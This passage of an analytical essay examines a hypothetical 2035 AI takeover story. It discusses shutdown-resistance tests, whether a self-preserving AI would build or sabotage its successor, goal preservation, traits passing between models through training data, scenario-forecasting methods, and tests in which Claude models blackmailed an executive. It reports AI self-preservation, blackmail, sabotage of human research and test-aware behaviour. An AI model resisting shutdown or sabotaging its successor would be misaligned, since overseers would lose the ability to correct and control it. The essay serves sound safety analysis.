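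Such tests would be more informative if researchers knew the tests could detect a drive when one was present. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models deliberately trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. An automated auditor put them through 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar events, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. In one conversation that scored 8, the model argued openly against shutdown, citing reasons such as the loss of accumulated context and unfinished work, but did not refuse or deceive. A model can evidently acquire a preference for survival and still leave the decision to people. Researchers could run the maths test on a model like this to see whether the test detects the preference.

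An instrumental goal is harder to distinguish from plain task pursuit. In ShutdownMod's runs without the verification tool, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the model continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay. That fits plain task pursuit. In Palisade's test, the models had to do something about the shutdown itself before they could continue. That fits an instrumental goal, though a narrow one that lasted only as long as the maths problems. A more decisive test would let a model give up some progress on its current task to prevent a later shutdown. An agent that pursued only its current task would have no reason to make that trade-off.

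An AI system can do serious damage even if it is only pursuing its assigned task. Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) concluded that the company's models had recklessly crossed limits while pursuing assigned exercises, and found no evidence that they had goals beyond those exercises.

Tests are worst at ruling out role-play as an explanation, because a model that suspects it is being tested can behave either better or worse. Gemini seems to have resisted more because it suspected a puzzle, while Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it wrote that it was in a test. Researchers therefore can't correct for the effect with a fixed adjustment. More realistic tests would help. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Transcripts based on real developers' sessions averaged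 0.79, about the same as genuine use at 0.81, while those based on benchmarks averaged 0.95 or more.

A model's written reasoning can also help distinguish between these explanations. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

In the 2035 story, the cabinet's shutdown order fails whichever explanation is right, but the remedy depends on the cause. Clear priorities and signed orders work well when the system is simply trying to finish its task or doubts who is giving the order. They would probably help much less if the system had acquired a goal in training and kept it hidden. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that appeared in the model's instructions, and they note that a system that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown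 would score as fully compliant. The successor in the 2035 story has a goal that nobody wrote into its instructions, and it runs much of the government that would have to order the shutdown.

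## Would a self-preserving AI system build its own successor?

In the 2035 story, the handover to a successor at step 4 is a shutdown for the old AI system. A system with a reason to resist ministers who want to switch it off would seem to have the same reason not to build its replacement.

In step 4 the old system steps aside, and only the new one, in step 5, acts to keep itself running, so the two steps don't flatly contradict each other. But the usual explanation for self-preservation is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and that applies to both systems. Anyone who uses it to explain step 5 also has to explain why the old system stepped aside in step 4.

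### The successor as a rival

The law professor Peter Salib develops this objection in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Many writers on AI risk assume that a capable system will improve itself as soon as it can, because being more capable helps with any goal. They also think that a more capable system with different goals endangers whoever built it. Salib points out that the builder could itself be an AI system. He uses "fear" metaphorically, to mean only that a system planning towards a goal would act as if it feared a rival.

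In Salib's main example, a system called AI1 makes paper clips and could build a more capable system, AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 a different task, such as collecting steel, AI2 might take apart AI1's hardware. If AI1 copies its reward function into AI2, and the function credits each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two compete for the same metal.

AI1 could avoid this by having both systems share one score. Even then, AI2 might learn the wrong goal, because training doesn't reliably teach a system to value what its score measures. For example, AI1 may value bending metal into clips because bending earned it rewards. AI2 may find that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. AI2 would make more clips, but AI1 would consider the metal wasted.

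Salib supports this step with an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests. Keys were scarce during training, so the agent learned to collect all of them. When the researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered every key before opening the last chest.

AI1 can't simply copy its learned goals into AI2, because they are spread over billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret. If AI1 retrained itself instead, its own goals might change. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib adds that a system whose goals had changed would defend the new ones, so AI1 couldn't count on changing back.

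Whether an AI system would hold back from building a successor depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor to itself. Salib expects recognition to come first and alignment last, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. A system that developed in this order would stop at roughly human level until it had solved alignment. If alignment turned out to be easier, the system could improve itself safely much sooner, but people would probably have solved alignment too.

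### When building would still pay

The objection depends on what the system values and on its alternatives. For example, suppose a system's goal is low electricity bills, and it scores each plan from 0 to 100. Staying in charge scores 60. Building a more capable successor scores 90 if the successor shares the goal and 0 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that it shares the goal, building the successor has the higher expected score when 90p > 60, or when p is above two thirds.

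Now suppose the system also assigns 40 points to its own operation. Staying in operation is then worth 100 points, and even a perfectly aligned successor is worth only 90. But if people will replace the system anyway, with a model that has only a 10% chance of sharing its goal, not building a successor is worth 9 points. The system loses the 40 points for its own operation whether or not it builds one.

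| Situation | Value of not building | Chance of a shared goal needed to build |
|---|---|---|
| It can stay, and values only low bills | 60 | Above 67% |
| It can stay, and also values its own operation | 100 | It never builds |
| People will replace it whatever it does | 9 | Above 10% |

Like the off-switch game, this calculation assumes that the system compares plans by their expected results. The objection is strongest in the middle row, where the system wants to survive for its own sake and can refuse. Several versions of the 2035 story are still possible in the other rows.

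### Goals that outlast the system

A system might care about its goals but not about itself. It would then retire willingly if its successor did the job better, as the delivery robot does when a new robot takes over its round. Salib largely accepts this, conceding in a footnote that a system might "accept replacement gladly" if the successor were perfectly aligned to its highest priorities. The objection is mainly about goal preservation, despite its language of threats and fear.

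Salib does give a reason to expect goals that refer to the system itself. Developers reward a model for what it does, and rewarding it for clips that someone else makes would teach it very little. A model might therefore learn to value "clips that I make", in which case even an exact copy would be a rival. But a model that learned to value clips in general would have earned the same rewards, so this training doesn't determine which goal it acquires. Tests of current models are also inconclusive. In Anthropic's blackmail study, most models acted against the executive even when the replacement had the same goals, while in the University of California research, models protected other models.

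If the goals don't refer to the system itself, the 2035 story still works with one change. The old system already has an unintended goal, builds a successor that shares it, and steps aside. *AI 2027* uses this version for Agent-4 and Agent-5. "Goal preservation" is then the right term for step 4. The successor still keeps itself running at step 5, but only because it is now the system pursuing the goal. In this version, as in *AI 2027*, people could discover the misalignment before the handover.

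### An AI that solves alignment

The old system might also be better than people at aligning a successor. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* suggests that an AI could learn to understand and edit its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or design an AI that is easier to understand. It concludes that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. Greater skill at alignment would raise p in the calculation, and a system that values only low bills builds a successor once p passes two thirds.

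This version of the story also involves goal preservation, but it further assumes that the system has worked out how to align a successor, which people have not, and that it keeps its methods from them. If it shared those methods, people could use them to align the successor to their own goals.

Some improvements require almost no alignment, such as running the same model on faster chips or running more copies of it. Salib considers faster hardware relatively safe for the system, but notes that getting it could involve building a chip factory, which people might notice. A large group of copies might also behave differently from any one copy, as companies and governments behave differently from the people in them.

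The risk of discovery would protect people less in the 2035 story. The system grants permits, sets budgets and allocates electricity, so a new data centre could look like ordinary public investment. The system could use such data centres to become much more powerful without building a successor. Step 4 would then be unnecessary, and "self-preservation" would be an accurate description, because the same system would stay in charge.

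### Orders and competition

Refusing to build a successor might not save the old system. A company that wants a better model can retrain the old system if it refuses, or give the work to another one. In this case, shown in the last row of the table, even a system that values its own operation does better by building the successor if it has more than a 10% chance of passing on its goal.

AI companies are under pressure to order their systems to build successors. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails. If several companies compete, systems that build good successors will also tend to displace those that don't. After a few generations, most of the systems in use would have been built by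 systems that either accepted their own replacement or had no choice.

Salib replies that AI systems might resist together. There could be few of them, and they might be able to inspect one another's code, which would make promises easier to check. They could also sabotage human researchers' work by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results.

The 2035 story would change considerably if the old system sabotaged its successor, appearing to work on it while making sure the work failed. The old system would stay in power, as Asimov's Machines and Colossus do, and "self-preservation" would be the right term if it did this to remain in operation. If it instead built the successor as ordered but gave it the old system's goal, the right term would be "goal preservation". If it simply followed orders, neither term would apply.

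### A system with no say

The old system might never consider whether it should be replaced. A company can decide to train a new model, assign the current one to write the code, and switch it off when the work is done. In that case, the AI system needs no motive for step 4 beyond doing its assigned work.

The 2035 story fits a reading in which the old system does its job and only the successor acquires self-preservation, during its own training and perhaps as an instrumental goal. This reading requires the fewest assumptions about the old system, but it makes the successor's goal an accident of training. Salib allows for something similar, since people could push AI beyond human level themselves or use narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals.

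### How much AI contributes to building AI

Today's models already do a large share of the work on their successors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

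| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
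| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion. The benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, warns that the results may not apply to more complex work.

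Salib predicted that progress would level off around human level, "at least if the AIs have any say". But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This suggests that people shouldn't count on AI systems to protect themselves by slowing AI development. It doesn't refute the argument about incentives, because current models may lack the long-term goals that the argument assumes or have no way to act on them.

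Anthropic has since said that it has met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company's safety policy provides two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The company can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

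In a filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its "overall rate of progress" and the models it expects to build, not because of anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the company's expected progress and the second is about a single model. Relying on expectations is sensible for a warning system, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

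Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version's figures, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

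### Who chooses the successor's goals

An AI system can do most of the work on a new model without deciding what that model should value. If an agent finds a bug slowing down a training run, the successor arrives sooner with the same goals. A model that grades a million of the successor's answers for honesty has much more influence over its values, because the grader's mistakes become part of what the successor learns. Anthropic has used models as graders since 2022, in a method called constitutional AI, but people wrote the principles that the graders apply.

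METR's figures are mostly about speed. Its public report doesn't break down AI's contribution by stage of training, so we can't tell from the 80% estimate how much AI influences the stages that shape a model's goals. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It describes "closing the loop", the point at which agents could build and train models themselves, as still in the future.

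The shift from helping to choosing could still happen gradually. Engineers might approve the old model's training data after reading a small sample, then approve its grading rules because earlier ones worked well. Anthropic warns in its filing that parts of its work could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". Under its policy, it therefore plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both employees and AI systems. A monitor closely related to the model it watches may share that model's unintended goals.

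Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A record of who wrote and approved each model's training goals would be more useful for judging step 4.

### Traits that pass between models

An old system can also influence its successor's goals without anyone choosing them. Companies often train new models on text that older ones wrote, and a new model may pick up habits that are visible in the text. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass even through text that seems unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*.

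In one experiment, researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, then trained a "student" model on it. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another experiment, the teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure computer code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers.

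The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to another copy of that model but not to Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. Cloud and colleagues also proved a simplified version of the result. If the two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output will not move the student away from the teacher, and will generally move it closer. The numbers therefore carry slight traces of how the teacher's weights changed, rather than a message about owls that any model could read. A student with the same starting weights tends to change in the same direction when trained on them.

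A follow-up, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Cloud and colleagues obtained many of their results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so the follow-up concentrates on models with downloadable weights. If the explanation is right, a company that retrains all of a model's weights should have much less reason to worry about this route.

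In the 2035 story, the risk would depend on how the old system builds the new one. A successor made by lightly retraining the old model could inherit a hidden trait from training data that human reviewers had read and approved. A successor trained from fresh weights probably would not inherit it in this way, though it could still copy any trait that was visible in the data. Inheritance alone can't explain why self-preservation first appears in the successor, because the old system must have a trait before it can pass it on. Either the old system already had the goal and nobody noticed, or the successor acquired it from its own training.

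## What a scenario can and cannot show about risk

Researchers can test single steps of the 2035 story, for example by ordering a model to shut down in the middle of a task. They can't run the whole story in advance, so to check whether the steps fit together, they have to write them out. Scenario writers claim that this can show that a path is coherent, expose hidden assumptions and help people prepare decisions. It doesn't show how likely the path is, and many scenario writers decline to estimate that.

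### What scenario writers claim

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five possible futures for policymakers. The team, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, started from nine yes-or-no questions. These include whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, and whether anyone knows a reliable way to align systems whose work people can no longer judge.

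Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The Centre for Future Generations discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. It grouped the rest into about ten stories, which it revised with advice from 20 outside experts. The result was five scenarios with two endings each.

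Every scenario comes with a list of assumptions. In "Plateau", for example, developers run out of high-quality text to train on, and AI agents keep failing at long tasks. A reader who disagrees with an assumption can see which scenario to set aside.

Comparing a scenario's alternative endings can help readers find its assumptions. In the "Take-off" scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, AI systems run entire organisations by 2030, and human leaders mostly approve what the systems recommend. In one ending, the systems continue to serve human welfare, more or less. In the other, most of them have been misaligned all along. In 2032 they have dozens of political and business leaders assassinated, then replace themselves with a joint successor called Descendent, which pursues a weighted compromise between their goals.

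The events before early 2030 are the same in both endings. The endings differ in whether the systems share people's goals, and a government living through the earlier events could not tell which ending it was heading for. Even the good ending would worry some readers, because many people withdraw from politics and feel they are no longer in control.

Descendent closely resembles Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, but the two stories are not independent evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre's outside experts, and the two teams exchanged feedback.

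The Centre considered giving each scenario a probability and decided against it. It also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered them less useful for planning, though not unlikely. The number of bad endings therefore doesn't measure how likely a bad ending is. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, written for the British government, deliberately leaves out any policy response so that officials can test their own policies against the scenarios. A disaster in such a scenario is what might happen if governments did nothing new.

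*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, starts from the other end. It assumes that AI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity within about a decade, and asks what could have caused this. The answers fall into five overlapping families:

- people use AI to cause a catastrophe
- misaligned AI harms or disempowers people
- a small group uses AI to take power
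- authoritarian countries gain power over democracies
- a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine

The main reason to compare risks is that a remedy for one can make another worse. Restricting the best models to the government and a few trusted companies would make them harder for terrorists to use, but it would also help a small group take power. Someone who had read only the 2035 story might recommend a single, heavily inspected AI system for the whole government. A second scenario, about a coup, would show how a small group could use such a system to seize power.

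The essay also notes that *AI 2027* and the 2035 story both assume that models will fail in a different way as they become more capable. When today's models misbehave, the failure is usually related to the task, as when a model follows the letter of an instruction but ignores its purpose. The essay calls this "bounded misalignment". Models that fail in this way have no common hidden goal, so one can monitor another with little risk that they will collude. The essay considers it possible that this will change, but less likely than it once seemed.

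When each model helps align the next, the risk depends heavily on whether misalignment grows or shrinks with each generation. If it shrank by 10% per generation, about a third would remain after ten generations. If it grew by 10%, there would be 2.6 times as much. The essay's author expects one or the other, because an exact balance would be a coincidence, and is optimistic that enough work can make it shrink. A scenario can draw attention to this question, but answering it requires measurements on real models.

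### Apollo Research's survey

A survey of many scenarios may not be a better guide to risk than a single one. Stix and colleagues, for example, started with 130 works and used three filters to select the 12 scenarios they costed. First, a passage had to explain in detail how events led to the outcome, as a story or an argument. Second, the outcome had to fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Forty scenarios passed both filters. Third, the outcome had to be concrete enough to cost.

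Besides the four that end in human extinction, two describe engineered pandemics and two the disruption of critical infrastructure. The rest describe a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. They fall into three degrees:

| Degree | Meaning | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain, costing less than about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, difficult but possible to contain | 8 |
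| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, and permanent | 4 |

The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. Because no scenario fell below it, they infer that "loss of control" should not cover minor incidents. That is a sensible use of the term, but the survey is weak evidence for it. Few people would write a detailed scenario about a minor incident, such as an AI agent buying the wrong groceries, so the lack of such scenarios may only reflect what writers find interesting.

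To plot the scenarios, Stix and colleagues converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

Extinction, at $550 trillion, scores 100. The grid scenario scores 84, although its cost of about $2.26 trillion is more than 240 times smaller. A logarithmic scale is reasonable for costs that differ so much, but it makes large errors look small. The lowest and highest estimates for the cyberdefence scenario differ by a factor of 20, but their scores are only nine points apart.

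The graph plots severity against persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), but both axes use the same cost, so every scenario lies on the diagonal and the second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues argue that longer-lasting harm usually costs more, and cite studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. But a high cost doesn't show that harm lasted long, since a hurricane can do enormous damage in a day.

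Permanent harm can cause little economic loss, and the 2035 story might even count as a gain by an economic measure. Stix and colleagues also excluded gradual human disempowerment, the outcome closest to the story's ending, because it was too uncertain for their method.

They invite others to find better measures than cost, and suggest health or wellbeing. They also point out that extinction may be overrepresented because it is unusually easy to cost. They give no likelihoods. A third of the costed scenarios in the literature end in extinction, but this doesn't mean that a third of real losses of control would.

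### Why detail makes a story less likely

A scenario needs detail to be useful, but every detail is another thing that has to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The second group gave higher estimates on average. That can't be right, because any future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension.

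This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine, but it also excluded every other way the break could have happened.

Readers can make the same mistake with the 2035 story. Suppose each of its seven steps has an 80% chance of happening, given the steps before it. Each step is likely, but the chance that all seven happen is only about 21% (0.8⁷). The story also specifies that the crisis comes by 2035 and that the system controls the electricity grid as well as the government. If each of these details has an even chance, the probability falls to about 5%, even though the details make the story easier to picture. These numbers are only illustrative.

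A detailed story can still give someone a good reason to think the general outcome is more likely. A person who believed that anyone could simply unplug a dangerous AI system might reconsider after reading how the system came to control the power supply. The exact story remains less likely than the general outcome, which could happen in other ways. For the same reason, a wrong date in *AI 2027* doesn't refute its account of how people could lose control.

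### Carlsmith's six premises

One way to guard against the conjunction fallacy is to drop the narrative, list the premises and give each a probability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI systems with advanced abilities that make plans and understand their own situation well enough to gain power over people. He estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

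| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
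| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The list makes it easier to see which premises people disagree about. Someone who now considers the first two certain and accepts the other four numbers gets about 10%. Small changes to the estimates also change the result a lot. Raising every estimate by ten percentage points, and capping the last at 100%, gives about 13%, while lowering every estimate by ten points gives about 1.6%. Few people can tell whether their confidence in such a premise should be 40% or 50%, so the 5% is best read as a rough summary of Carlsmith's judgement in 2021.

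Carlsmith's argument requires much less than the 2035 story. It has no premise about a successor, a power grid or a law that gives an AI system authority, so a reader could reject all three and still have to consider the 5% estimate. But an AI system could take control of one country, as in the 2035 story, without meeting the fifth premise, which concerns all of humanity.

### Risks with many routes

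Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's premises can also make a risk look too small, because the product covers only one route to the outcome. If a disaster could happen in five independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of avoiding all five is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. The chance of at least one happening is about 23%, more than four times the chance of any single route.

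The Windows on Theory essay says that if AI does turn out badly, the result will probably be a "hot mess" with no single cause, comparable to the outbreak of the First World War. Nobody could estimate the risk of such an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one chain of events.

The size of the correction depends on how much the routes overlap. The total would still be 5% if all five required the same misaligned AI system and always happened together, but 25% if no two could happen together. Someone who argues that there are many routes therefore has to show that they are distinct and that none is negligible, since five routes with a 0.1% chance each add up to only about 0.5%.

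The 2035 story has several alternative routes of this kind. Asimov's Machines gain authority without a law, and Colossus takes control before anyone builds its successor. If a successor had a 30% chance of being built, that would multiply the probability of this version of the story by 0.3. The same factor would not apply to loss of control in general, because an AI system that never builds a successor could also refuse to shut down.

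As with Wood's chain of disasters, multiplication also understates a risk if people judge each premise on its own instead of assuming that the earlier ones are true. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that an AI system will resist shutdown and a 40% chance that it will succeed if it tries, for a product of 16%. But a capable system might resist only when it expected to succeed, so its chance of success if it tries could be 80%, which would double the product to 32%.

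### Thirty years of "cyber doom"

In October 2026 Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe and trying to educate members of Congress about it. The companies reportedly expected a catastrophe within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water.

Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that American cybersecurity policy has followed the same script for thirty years. In this script, a catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario prompts it to act sooner. News media then treat serious people's worries as evidence that the danger is real.

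The phrase comes from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. In the 1990s RAND used the name for a wargaming method. The scenario in a well-known 1996 study had Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Many similar exercises followed that study. Some were secret, some were on live television, and some were little more than advertising for security companies.

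Lawson accepts that emergency planning is important and that some wargames are serious research, but objects that a company can use an imagined disaster to win support for policies that benefit it, much as it might use its own research as marketing. Lawson also warns that appeals to fear often backfire.

Warnings can change people's minds. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), researchers asked people about AI before and after they read a passage. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to readers' views, but warning of AI's dangers changed them substantially. An inaccurate warning might well have had the same effect, so a scenario's success in persuading the public or Congress is not evidence that it is right.

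The best answer to Lawson is that a company's warning can be true whatever its motives, and that thirty years without a catastrophic cyberattack are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the chance of such an attack had been 10% every year, the chance of avoiding one for thirty years would have been about 4%. At 3% a year, it would have been about 40%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the repeated predictions of imminent disaster, but only weak evidence against a risk of a few percent a year. A 3% annual risk adds up to about 26% over ten years, which is easily enough to justify emergency plans.

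The record is also less relevant if conditions have changed. GovAI considered the need to coordinate attacks on many targets at once the main obstacle to a very large attack on the American grid, and teams of AI agents might be able to manage that coordination. Finding out whether they can requires security tests rather than tabletop exercises.

This answer is a better defense of the planning than of the forecast. If no such attack has happened by October 2027, the companies' reported prediction will have been wrong, and people should trust the next one less. Companies could address much of Lawson's criticism by publishing the assumptions behind their exercises, as the Centre for Future Generations did, and by letting outsiders run some of the exercises.

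### Whether stories about AI change AI

Language models learn from internet text, including *AI 2027*, discussions of AI safety and science fiction about hostile machines. Some researchers worry that a model could learn from such text how people expect AI systems to behave, and then behave that way. They call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. If the effect is strong, publishing the 2035 story could make its events slightly more likely.

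Early in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed *reward hacking* (cheating to get a high score) without demonstrating it. Some of the models then cheated more. Further training like that which companies give their products removed the most serious behaviour.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test that began at the start of a model's training. They trained four versions of a fairly small model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The first learned from ordinary internet text. The second learned from the same text with most material about AI removed, including stories about villains such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

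The researchers then asked each version to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of situations. For one question, taken from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs Agent-5, they asked whether the model would make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Only some of the questions matched situations in the artificial documents.

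| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra bad examples had a small effect, which disappeared on questions they did not match. The good examples had a much larger effect that carried over to the other questions. A model guessing between the two answers would score 50%, so the 45% and 51% may partly reflect guessing by a small model.

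Tice and colleagues then trained all four versions to be safe and helpful assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had read about aligned AI. Surprisingly, the version with extra bad examples was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model already has a clear concept of it. However, some versions that read the bad examples only near the end of their initial training stayed more misaligned.

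OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about misaligned AI, another on the same number about aligned AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained extensively in reasoning, but not in safety. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, they still differed in the expected order, though by less. In more realistic conversations, the first two versions mostly behaved similarly, and as well as or better than the third. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

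Anthropic has made the strongest claim about the influence of fiction. After Claude models blackmailed an executive in its tests, the company wrote on X that the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. The evidence comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). *Teaching Claude Why* argues that Claude's safety training consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered work as an agent, so in an unfamiliar and dramatic situation Claude fell back on what it had learned from earlier text about how an AI behaves in such a story.

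Two of their results support this explanation. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if its safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude. And the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AI, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

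These experiments show that good stories can reduce the behaviour, but not that bad stories caused it, since good stories could reduce it whatever the cause. To test the cause directly, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without the bad stories. Kutasov and colleagues write only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But doing well on the test does not ensure good behavior elsewhere. After training on very similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

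Good stories may not have a lasting effect either. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose crews for fictional trading ships. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens (pieces of text) about dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the practice examples favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

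The results suggest that stories influence a model most in situations like the ones they describe, and that later training can easily outweigh them. These findings are a weak reason to stop publishing scenarios about dangerous AI. Developers worried about this effect can add documents about well-behaved AI to the training data. Tice and colleagues found that this worked much better than removing text about AI.

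After Baines and colleagues turned their model towards profit, it could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. In the 2035 story, officials who asked the successor about its principles could get equally reassuring answers. To find out what it would do, they would have to test it on decisions where its principles conflict with its other incentives.
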